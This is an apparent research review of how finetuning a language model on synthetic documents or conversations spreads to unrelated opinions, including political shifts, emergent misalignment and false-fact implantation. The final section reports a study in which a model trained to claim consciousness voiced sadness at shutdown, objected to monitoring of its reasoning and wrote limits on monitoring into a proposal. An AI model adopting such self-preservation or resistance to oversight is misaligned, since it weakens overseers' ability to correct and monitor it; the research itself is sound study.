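Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts by treating a neutral assistant as 1,000 times more likely than a secular, left-wing determinist, and that the determinist is twice as likely as the assistant to write each new document. After five documents, the neutral assistant is still about 31 times more likely. After ten, the two are about level, and after fifteen, the determinist is about 33 times more likely. The model would then give the determinist's answers on tax and church, although none of the documents mentioned either. Real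 training adjusts a model's weights gradually and needn't involve this calculation, but the example shows that many small hints could add up to a fairly sudden change.

The persona account also predicts when the persona should stay the same. A neutral assistant could have written an encyclopaedia entry describing hard determinism, so the entry is weak evidence about the speaker. A model could also fit the documents by learning a narrow exception, such as "the usual Assistant, except that it denies free will". The account therefore depends on models being more likely to learn a familiar type of person than an odd mixture of traits.

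### What models know about linked opinions

A model can infer a speaker's other opinions only if it has learned which opinions go together. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of social issues. They then told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, how a person had responded to one statement and asked it to predict that person's response to another, covering every pair of statements and every possible first response.

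The correlations in GPT-4o's predictions closely followed those among real people (r = 0.77), and still did when Ma and Powell kept only pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings (r = 0.724). In one such pair, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58).

GPT-4o also exaggerated the links between statements. Human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while most of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. This looks like stereotyping, but part of it probably comes from the method, because Ma and Powell asked for a single best guess each time. If people who agree with one statement are only slightly more likely to agree with another, the best guess may still be "agree" every time.

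A model's ability to predict linked opinions isn't evidence that it tracks stereotypes rather than entailments. As Ma and Powell point out, some opinions go together because one supports the other. GPT-4o could have predicted those links by working out what the first opinion implied.

Smaller models do worse at predicting people's opinions. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine open models could predict whether real users of a debating website would agree with a proposition. The models received a user's demographic details, earlier opinions, both or neither. The score weights "agree" and "disagree" equally, and guessing gives about 50.

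| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Philosophy | 50.7 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Music | 50.4 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| All subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

The demographic details could include a user's political and religious outlook, so the gains on politics and religion are less impressive than they look. Still, these models learned some links between who people are and what they think, and they learned them much better for religion than for sport.

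### Economics answers that change views on crime

A model may know about these links without following them in its own answers. The best evidence that its answers can follow them comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers took 200 questions about economics and prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the question of what governments should tax, for instance, the right-leaning answer stresses the harm done by taxing capital, while the left-leaning answer recommends progressive taxes and an end to special rates for capital gains. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers checked that they kept to economics.

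They also prepared two sets of answers to 100 questions about musical taste. When a question offers a choice between country music and hip-hop, the answer in one set is country, for its storytelling, and the answer in the other is hip-hop, for its inventiveness. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked all the copies about other subjects. A language model scored the answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing).

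Graham and colleagues define the shift on a question p as

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, trained model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where k is the kind of opinion they are scoring, such as cultural taste, and s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers. If the original model averages 0.55 on a question and the trained model averages 0.35, the shift is −0.20, which is a move to the right. They average the shifts over all the questions in a category and count the category as changed only if the result differs significantly from zero. The table gives six of the ten political and moral categories.

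| Category | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Right-leaning music | Left-leaning music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
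| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.11 |

The two slanted economics models and the two music models moved in the expected direction in all ten categories. The right-leaning economics model shifted most on criminal justice, the category closest to the bicycle thief case. The economics training also changed answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food, but it barely affected 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The shifts therefore weren't just a general change in how GPT-4.1 answers questions.

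The balanced answers also moved the model to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics leans right compared with GPT-4.1, which starts out somewhat left-wing. Comparing the right-leaning model with the balanced one is a fairer way to isolate the effect of the right-leaning content, and it reduces the shift on crime from 0.32 to 0.21.

The results also hold without a language model as judge. When the models had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option on 159 questions, the left-leaning economics model chose the left-wing option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-leaning one 23%. A second test compared the models with members of the public using OpinionsQA, which has 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the original GPT-4.1 was 0.047 closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This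 gap fell to 0.008 in the right-leaning economics model and rose to 0.072 in the left-leaning one.

The gap grew because the left-leaning model's similarity to Republicans fell from 0.662 to 0.628, while its similarity to Democrats fell only slightly, from 0.709 to 0.701. If it had been imitating real Democrats accurately, it should have become more like them. Perhaps it was imitating an exaggerated picture of the left, similar to the picture of a determinist one could assemble from popular writing, or perhaps it had just become more opinionated.

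### Tone, prompts and extreme answers

Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, keeping the questions and the content the same. The average shift over the ten categories fell from about 0.20 to 0.13 for the right-leaning answers and from 0.19 to 0.16 for the left-leaning ones. The persona account explains this well, because text that sounds like the usual Assistant is weaker evidence that the speaker has changed. If the model had learned only from the content, changing the style should not have affected the shift.

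A second experiment on tone trained models on answers to 100 questions about food safety. One set of answers was accurate and plainly written, and another was accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The researchers then tested the models on 40 prompts in which users described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.74 for resisting these ideas, and the model trained on the wellness-style answers scored 0.58. The wellness-style model had become more willing to go along with false claims about medicine, even though it had learned no false claims about food.

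The judge also rated this model's answers as more credulous on every other subject, but that is weaker evidence because the judge was probably responding partly to tone. The model's score on the 46 control questions also rose, by 0.27.

The researchers next put five of the training answers in the original model's prompt, instead of training on them, and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this worked nearly as well as training. Right-leaning examples shifted the model's answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 from training. On crime, however, the right-leaning examples moved the model slightly to the left (+0.07), whereas training moved it well to the right (−0.28). Left-leaning examples shifted its answers on crime by +0.18, almost as much as training did (+0.19).

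Graham and colleagues conclude that a few examples in a prompt show which way training will shift a model, and that training shifts it further. The left-leaning results support this, but right-leaning examples had almost no average effect outside economics. An experimenter who put hard determinism in a prompt and saw no change in the model's answers about tax couldn't safely assume that training would also leave those answers unchanged.

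Training also made some models more extreme. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out far-right views and 85 for far-left ones, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the far-right prompts, the right-leaning economics model 0.28 and the right-leaning music model 0.65. But the balanced economics model also scored 0.28, so right-wing content can't be the whole explanation. Many of the prompts pushed for an extreme answer, and a model that had learned to answer academic questions directly may have been more likely to comply.

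Eight neutral questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", give clearer results. The original and balanced models never gave an extreme answer to these. The right-leaning economics model did so 28% of the time (95% confidence interval 7% to 48%), and the right-leaning music model did so 51% of the time. Some of the economics model's answers suggested that differences between racial groups were largely inherited. Free-market economics doesn't imply this, and most people who favour low taxes presumably wouldn't volunteer it.

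The effect weakened when the researchers added 200 ordinary answers on subjects such as programming and productivity. The left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's average shift nearly disappeared, and only environment and science still showed a significant change. The researchers think the right-leaning shift was easier to weaken because it went against GPT-4.1's existing leaning. The web pages that Slocum and colleagues mix into synthetic documents might weaken a change of persona in a similar way.

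A repeat with a smaller open model, Google's Gemma-3 12B, produced smaller shifts, 0.04 to the right after training on right-leaning economics and 0.09 to the left after training on left-leaning economics. Balanced economics moved the model 0.06 to the right, further than right-leaning economics did, so the rightward result is hard to interpret. The forced-choice questions separated the two better, as the share of left-wing choices fell by 18 percentage points after right-leaning training and by about 6 after balanced training.

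### Whether the economics result is only a stereotype

Some of these changes could be inferences from the economics answers. The right-leaning answers often assume that people respond to incentives and that government intervention costs more than it seems to. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to oppose many environmental rules, and perhaps to expect longer sentences to deter crime. In one case, a model trained on right-leaning business advice explained the small number of women in technical jobs as a "natural equilibrium" that appears when firms hire without quotas. The argument is weak, but it applies market reasoning to a new subject, just as a determinist model would have to apply its premises to a new subject to judge the thief.

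The music models are a better test, because preferring country to hip-hop is no reason to favour tougher sentences. Yet the right-leaning music model shifted about as far on crime as the right-leaning economics model. Graham and colleagues wrote the music answers to sound like a conservative, working-class American, and a few of the answers express values. For children, one recommends songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy", and a concern for decency could well affect someone's views on education. That concern seems much less likely to affect their views on the environment, where the right-leaning music model moved by −0.31.

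In the polls, 200 answers about economics changed a model's views on economic inequality no more than 100 answers about pop music did. If models changed by reasoning from premises, the economics answers should have had the larger effect. On the poll about inequality, the left-leaning economics model ended up 0.14 closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and the left-leaning music model 0.15. On the 2020 poll about guns, the figures were 0.21 and 0.23. Some similarity is expected, since any move to the left will show up most where the parties disagree most. Even so, both models seem to have learned something like "left-wing" and answered accordingly.

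A model trained on fifty answers to questions about workplace policy moved left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics model, with a very similar pattern across categories. The answers recommended caution about ending remote work, for example, because of the burden on carers and disabled employees.

Another pair of datasets suggests that models can learn something more specific than a position on a left–right scale. Graham and colleagues trained a model on snobbish praise of classical music. It moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but to the left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10). A model that had simply learned to be more right-wing should have moved the same way on everything. The researchers attributed the mixed result to the persona, since a snobbish music professor doesn't have a clear place on the political right.

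One result fits neither logical implication nor social stereotype. The original model chose "right" in 44.5% of questions such as which way to turn at a fork. After training on right-leaning economics, it chose "right" 49% of the time, and after left-leaning economics, 36.1%. No economic premise supports turning right at a fork, and doing so isn't part of the stereotype of a conservative. The training must also have strengthened associations with the words "left" and "right". A change that logic doesn't explain therefore isn't necessarily evidence of a stereotype.

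### From insecure code to old bird names

Researchers had seen narrow training spread this widely before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts the first demonstration of the effect, called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to produce insecure computer code then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to the persona account, a malicious person might hand over insecure code without a warning, so a model trained to do this takes on the rest of that person's character too. *Story Imprinting* cites research that found features for malicious personas inside a model and showed that they help cause the effect.

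A model could instead have learned only to write bad code. Graham and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn. If that holds for metaphysical beliefs, a model might more readily become a typical determinist than an otherwise unchanged assistant who denies free will.

The training data need not be harmful. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, describes a result by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century even when the topic wasn't birds. An old bird name is good evidence of when the speaker lived, though it doesn't logically imply anything about the date. Betley and colleagues call such effects weird generalisation.

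In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, all true of Adolf Hitler. The model took on Hitler's identity and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It can't have inferred those answers from the content of the facts, since being born in Austria gives no one a reason to hold Hitler's opinions. But together the facts point to one man whose views are described at length in the training data, whereas "hard determinist" is a much vaguer description.

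The style of training data alone can change a model's politics. In an informal experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 passages from an old essay on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A language model classified almost all the passages as politically neutral, yet GPT-4.1 gave markedly more authoritarian answers to a political questionnaire after training on them. A smaller effect remained when half the passages kept their original wording. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have inferred these answers from the content, since the essay is about evolution. However, training data written by one model can also carry hidden traits of that model to another, and this experiment doesn't rule that out.

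All these models learned to speak in a certain way, whereas synthetic documents mostly describe other people. *Story Imprinting* suggests that training on such descriptions may still change a model's persona. Its experiments used only third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant could still pick up the characters' traits even though the stories did not directly describe it. According to the paper's subtitle, assistants absorb traits from characters "they resemble". A well-read neuroscientist who politely denies free will is probably more like the Assistant than a murderer in a novel who does the same.

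*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also finds that closeness matters. Its experiments trained models with a fixed piece of text, or prefix, before each prompt, and measured how far the new behaviour spread when the prefix was absent or different. The behaviour spread more widely when the researchers had first made the model's answers with the prefix more like its ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the economics results, where answers in the Assistant's usual style had less effect. A familiar voice may make it easier for a change to spread but provide less evidence of a new speaker.

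Political opinions on different topics may also depend on some of the same individual units, or neurons, inside a model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect a model's political answers, using left-wing and right-wing answers on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They found some neurons that affected opinions on one topic and others that affected opinions on several. Suppressing 5% of neurons during training on one topic was enough to limit how far the change spread to others, and their method reduced the spread by 20% on average.

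One would expect these general neurons if a model represented "left-wing person" as a single thing, but also if it represented a shared premise that affects opinions on several topics, such as "governments should intervene to protect people". Most of the spread remained after the treatment, so the neurons the researchers suppressed can't account for all of it.

Some broad changes may occur because the model has become worse at keeping characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that harmful training may have this effect, as well as or instead of selecting a worse character. The models in its experiments gave more ratings at the ends of the scale and fewer in the middle. If a determinist model suddenly recommended a top tax rate of 90%, it might be showing this kind of damage, regardless of what determinists think about tax.

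### Sports fans without their region's politics

Terry expected favourite sports teams to have the same effect as country music. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. The Southern set had 99 examples and the coastal set 98, each answering the same question with only a team's name. He had registered nine political questions in advance, and he predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

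The two trained models gave similar answers to most of the questions, and neither had a clear political leaning. Both supported the right to bear arms, a conservative position, more than the original model did, but both also supported abortion. Their answers still differed a good deal from the original model's. For example, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage 9 out of 9, while both trained models sometimes rated theirs 1.

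The original model usually says that as an AI it has no personal opinions. One of Terry's two explanations is that training it on nearly a hundred firm preferences may have taught it to express opinions in general, which would explain why both models changed in similar ways. Experiments on determinism could have the same problem, since a model could change its answer on tax just because it had learned to express opinions.

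His other explanation is that the training made the models less coherent. When he asked them to justify their more surprising ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1, the Southern model once explained that "Marriage equality is a basic human right", and another time said it had meant to say 9. If the models were partly producing noise, their ratings would spread out without moving towards anyone's politics. Noise explains less well why the two models resembled each other.

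The result counts against a simple version of the persona account, in which any hint about a speaker makes the model adopt that speaker's politics. It counts less against the version in which a model infers the speaker who best explains the text. No real fan has 99 favourite teams, so the Southern answers look more like names from a list than the opinions of a man from Alabama. Unlike the answers about country music, they also contain no sentences that could reveal a manner or an attitude. And the models that Malone and colleagues tested inferred little about a user's opinions on sport from demographic details, so Qwen may not have learned the link well enough to infer demographic details from opinions on sport.

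By the same reasoning, a thousand profiles of outspoken, secular neuroscientists might change a model's view of church, while documents that only state hard determinism might not.

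## The case that implanted beliefs barely reach moral judgement

Training a model on documents that only state hard determinism might change neither its view of the thief nor its view of church. On this third account of what an implant does, the model can explain hard determinism and defend it against objections, but it blames the thief as heavily as before. Any change in its verdicts would happen because the training had made it less reliable in general.

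The way training works gives some reason to expect implanted beliefs to have little effect on moral judgement. Each step adjusts the model's weights to make the documents easier to predict. If the documents discuss free will and never mention theft, training on them doesn't directly push the model towards a different answer about theft. That answer will change only if the model produces it with some of the same internal machinery that the documents altered. A model may have learned how to talk about free will from philosophy lectures and how to talk about stolen bicycles from newspapers and advice columns, with little connecting the two. Similarly, the judges in the study by Genschow and colleagues came to doubt free will but recommended the same sentences.

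### How far a false belief spreads

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for changes in beliefs closely related to the implanted one. It uses SDF to implant three false claims: that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter, that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, and that the result of a calculation depends on where in the world you do it. It tests two small Llama-3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 40,000 to 80,000 documents per claim.

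Each claim came with 20 related statements that it makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. For the dwarf planet claim, one was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. There were also 20 negations of these statements and 20 unrelated controls, such as "Sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins". A probe, the kind of classifier that Slocum and colleagues used, scored each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true) from the model's internal activations. The table gives the average score before training, with the change in brackets.

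| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen butter | 3B | 0.27 (+0.53) | 0.48 (+0.27) | 0.40 (−0.06) |
| Frozen butter | 8B | 0.09 (+0.38) | 0.47 (−0.02) | 0.40 (−0.05) |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 (+0.05) | 0.82 (+0.05) | 0.38 (0) |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 (+0.09) | 0.68 (−0.06) | 0.29 (−0.03) |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 (+0.21) | 0.64 (+0.10) | 0.59 (−0.22) |
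| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 (+0.54) | 0.44 (+0.16) | 0.54 (−0.26) |

The smaller model's scores for the related statements rose every time, as they should if the model was working out consequences. But its scores for the unrelated controls moved too, so part of the rise may have been unrelated to the claims. The larger model's control scores were steadier, but its scores for the related statements didn't rise at all for two of the three claims.

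If that pattern continued in larger models, it would count against entailment-tracking, because better models would keep a new belief more isolated. But the results for the 8B model are weak evidence of that trend. Its score for the frozen butter claim only reached 0.47, so the probe didn't class the claim as true, and a model that doesn't accept a claim shouldn't be expected to accept its consequences. The dwarf planet claim started at 0.85 and had little room to rise. Only the mathematics claim rose a long way and ended high, and it was the one that spread. It also had twice as many documents as the butter claim.

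A model could also accept a claim, reason well and barely change its view of related statements, since one new dwarf planet is a poor reason to think that schools have rewritten their curricula. The probe's scores also aren't consistent probabilities. In the 3B model, the butter documents raised the scores for related statements by 0.27 but lowered those for their negations by only 0.06, when the two changes should have been equal in size. In a comment thread about the experiment, Vella Zarb suggests extending a method that checks a model's answers for logical consistency, so that the scores for a statement and its negation have to add up to 1.

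Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model usually used its implanted claims in related tasks, so the 8B model's failures probably don't show a general limit. They do show that a model can accept a claim without accepting what the claim makes likely, even for simple facts.

### Damage that looks like a change of mind

The same experiment tested plain truths, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, and plain falsehoods, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. Before training, the 8B model's average score was 0.90 for the true statements and 0.02 for the false ones, a gap of 0.88. Training on false facts narrowed the gap to 0.78 for butter, 0.73 for the dwarf planet and 0.67 for mathematics, mostly because the true statements scored lower. The 3B model's gap shrank about half as much on average, mostly because the false statements scored higher. Refitting the probe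 after training didn't remove the effect.

Falsehood may not be the whole cause. Training on flight-booking or ordinary helpful conversations barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, which *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* attributes to the change of subject. Training on tens of thousands of documents about free will would also be a change of subject, whether or not hard determinism is false.

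A loss of confidence could look very much like hard determinism. Suppose that after training, a model's rating of the thief's blame falls from 8 out of 10 to 6, and its rating of the rescuer's praise falls from 9 to 7. Hard determinism implies that both should fall, but they would also fall if all the model's answers had drifted towards the middle. The honest passer-by who left the bicycle alone would help to tell these explanations apart, because hard determinism gives no reason to start blaming her, whereas drift might raise her blame from 0 to 2.

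People disagree about how often such training damages a model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 post, examines models that researchers had given particular traits in order to study them, some partly by SDF, and calls their behaviour "fried". A commenter on the post who had helped to make some of the models considers most of the evidence weak and suggests that the models were roughly as good at being assistants as before. But the commenter had also seen reasoning models lose their ability to reason after training on answers that contained no reasoning.

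Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into a version of this problem when it tried to give Gemini 3 Flash good character traits. For weeks, training on documents about the traits often caused severe losses of ability. One safety test gave the model tools and checked whether it would break rules to reach a goal. A model that can no longer use its tools can't break the rules with them, and it may make up an excuse for not trying, so its failure can easily be mistaken for a principled refusal. Anyone testing a determinist model would similarly need to know that it can still reason about blame before drawing conclusions from its leniency.

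### Knowing a principle and acting on it

The team trained the model on documents that imitated Reddit threads, emails and research papers and described a Gemini that already had the traits. Early models trained on these documents could list the traits but didn't reliably show them, though the team eventually got useful results. The team also trained the model on conversations in which the assistant showed the traits without referring to the list. The documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to name the traits when asked for, say, three important values, but the conversations changed its behaviour more reliably. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, including one in which the model played a therapist and a simulated client tried to get it to confirm a delusion. The documents improved behaviour on most of the tests, often adding to the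 effect of the conversations.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, produced a sharper split between stating a principle and following it. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews, either by a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens that included many documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then gave it ordinary chat training, and finally trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

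When the two principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples had not determined which principle it would follow, but the documents had, much as in the cheese experiment. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the clerk picked the cheapest crew even though this broke the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although its knowledge of the charter and its likelihood of stating a preference for following rules over making a profit were about the same as before.

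This resembles a model that defends hard determinism but still blames the thief. A missing bridge premise can't explain it, because the charter explicitly states which crew should get the job. When the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning (training by reward), it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. They don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

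An ordinary chat model has presumably seen far more than 164 examples of people condemning theft. In the trading experiment, though, the conflicting examples came after the documents. An experimenter who implants determinism in a finished chat model trains on the documents last, which should give the belief a better chance of affecting its moral judgements. Most of the conditions also had only one training run.

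Another of their results concerns two of the charter's rules that never came up in the example assignments. Training on the documents raised how often GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules from 19% to 53%, and how often a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed clerks applying the two rules with documents that only described them. To test whether a model can infer leniency from hard determinism, an experimenter has to leave out every document that shows a determinist being lenient, though those documents may be the ones that would have had the most effect.

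OpenAI's experiment used stories rather than principles. The researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behave well, one on the same number in which they behave badly, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning about mathematics, code and other questions. None had safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

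On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the versions ranked in the expected order. On a wider range of conversations, the version that had read about good AI systems and the one that had read about bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. On one benchmark, the version that had read about bad AI systems did better. On tasks that required tools, the versions did not differ significantly on average.

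OpenAI suggests that the stories may have worked by bringing AI safety to the model's attention, however the fictional systems behaved. Similarly, if a model blames the thief less after training on 40,000 documents denying free will, the cause may be that it now considers upbringing and excuses more, and documents defending free will might have had the same effect. To detect this, the model would have to be compared with one trained on the opposite claim, not just with an untrained one.

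The moral status of AI systems may be a similar case. According to *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a model readily accepted that AI systems are moral persons, but its answers changed in only some contexts.

### Whether the form of training decides

The Gemini result suggests that training on documents teaches a model what to say about a principle, while training on conversations teaches it what to do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, draws a similar conclusion about beliefs. Training on political conversations had less effect on questions further from the training data, but it still affected results on the separate task on gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis didn't change answers even to loosely related questions.

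The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences affects actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts. If so, SDF on hard determinism would change the model's answers about free will but not its judgement of the thief. Training it to answer as a determinist might change that judgement and much else.

But the study could have come out the same way even if form made no difference, because the conversations and the documents also differed in other ways. In a liberal conversation, the speaker says what they want, which gives a model something to act on. A document about overdiagnosis describes what is happening in hospitals, and whether that calls for different behaviour depends on what the model already values. Political labels are also closely tied to views about gender, whereas people who worry about overdiagnosis are not a familiar type whose other opinions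 a model could copy. And the documents about factory farming may have added little new information, since a model has probably already been trained on a good deal of text about it.

Research on ordinary model development also suggests that training on conversations shapes a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through assistant training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found that training on example answers generally sets a model's values, and that later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changes them. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven pairs of open models and traced geopolitical bias to assistant training rather than to earlier training on web pages and books. If assistant training also sets a model's judgement of theft, documents that look like web pages may be unable to change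 it. However, the two stages differ in content as well as format. The web contains arguments for every side of most questions, whereas a set of example answers tends to favour one side.

Wu and colleagues come closest to separating form from content, because they used the same sentences in all four formats. The therapy worksheet had the least effect on other subjects even though Qwen3-8B learned that version best, so poor learning doesn't explain the difference. The word "I" doesn't explain it either, because a first-person thought record affected other subjects less than a third-person report of Sam's thoughts. The effect seems to depend on whether the model produces the sentences as its own answer to someone.

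Even so, changing the format only reduced the spread. The weakest format kept at least half of the effect in each of the three models tested. The effect also depended partly on whose belief the training text expressed. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam more than their judgements of themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse, though the differences were only two to four percentage points. A model trained on ten thousand profiles of determinists may similarly learn what determinists think more than it adopts determinism itself.

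One result counts against this view. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B to care about animals, using documents for one version and questions with answers for the other. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the version trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, without telling the model that it ought to care about animals. In a related experiment, a model trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people.

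This shouldn't have happened if the third view were right about documents in general. But the document-trained model had about 27 times as much relevant text to learn from (5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million), which could account for the gap. Unrelated chat training also quickly narrowed the gap, to 47.9% against 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and later closed it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also varied the documents' subject. Some discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. Others claimed that training an AI system to be a good assistant also leads it to care about animals and other non-human beings. The second kind made the model noticeably more compassionate. So a document can affect the persona without being written in the first person, as long as it describes the kind of speaker the model presents itself as. A document that says "AI assistants don't believe in free will" might therefore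 have an effect closer to that of chat training than to that of a textbook on determinism.

This suggests that the form of the text may affect which pattern appears. If so, text that the model produces as its own answer, or that describes assistants like it, should act mainly on the persona and bring in opinions that are associated with the belief but don't follow from it. Impersonal text about the world should produce only changes that follow from the claim, or no changes. The political conversations fit the first prediction, since stating conservative beliefs about taxes or guns, for instance, gives little reason to treat men and women differently. The larger Llama-3 model fits the second, since its related statements moved for one claim out of three while its controls stayed fairly steady. But neither study measured both patterns in both forms, and *Story Imprinting* found that third-person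 stories can change a persona too.

The documents for the impersonal version should mention as few believers as possible. Removing them may not make the documents much less convincing. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to remove every affiliation and sign of credibility, and the models accepted the claims just as well. Those claims were factual, though, and a text on free will that names no philosophers might be less convincing. But it would allow a direct comparison, in which one model is trained on sentences about free will as textbook prose and another on the same sentences as its own answers. If form changes only the size of the effect, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the textbook model's answers about the thief, the tax rate and the church should shift in the same way as the other model's, but less. If documents really change only the answers to direct questions,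 the textbook model should answer differently about free will and the same as before about everything else.

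## Two close experiments: consciousness and moral personhood

The two published experiments closest to implanting a metaphysical belief each use one of the two forms of training just compared. *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on answers in which it said it was conscious. The other experiment, mentioned earlier, used synthetic documents to teach a model that certain AI systems are moral persons. Philosophers dispute both claims, as they dispute hard determinism, and both bear on how we ought to treat someone.

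Both claims are also about AI systems, which changes what a stereotype would look like. Nearly everyone believes that they themselves are conscious, so a model has no distinctive group of believers to imitate. It could instead imitate a conscious character, such as a robot in a novel or an ordinary human being.

### A model that says it is conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. Chua and colleagues trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which it claims both but still calls itself an AI. They take no position on whether any model is conscious. They wanted to know what else a model says once it claims to be conscious, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 already says it may be conscious, in line with Anthropic's constitution.

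They then tested 20 preferences that the training examples never mention, using single questions and longer conversations led by an automated auditor. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed a desire for memory that lasts between conversations, objected to having its reasoning monitored, and stated that AI systems deserve moral consideration and aren't mere tools. The largest shifts were in self-preservation (shutdown, deletion of its weights and changes to its character), autonomy and the privacy of its reasoning. Its stated views on having a body and on red-teaming (testers attacking a model to find its weaknesses) didn't clearly change.

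Some of this affected what the model did. In one task, a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, and it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. Chua and colleagues don't count this as misbehaviour, because the colleague had asked for the model's own contribution and the model hid nothing. The model acted on its new preferences only when invited to, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with them. It also expressed empathy towards people more often.

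A model trained in the same way to say that it runs on a toaster behaved much like the original, so learning to make odd claims about itself isn't enough to produce the shifts. A model trained to say that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from one trained to say that it was a conscious AI. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. Telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally had the same effects, but much stronger. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, with no extra training, scored much like the trained GPT-4.1 on several preferences.

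The experiment depends on keeping the preferences out of the training answers. Chua warned a reader who was thinking of repeating it that the answer to "Do you have feelings?" mustn't mention anger at being shut down, because that would train the model directly on a preference.

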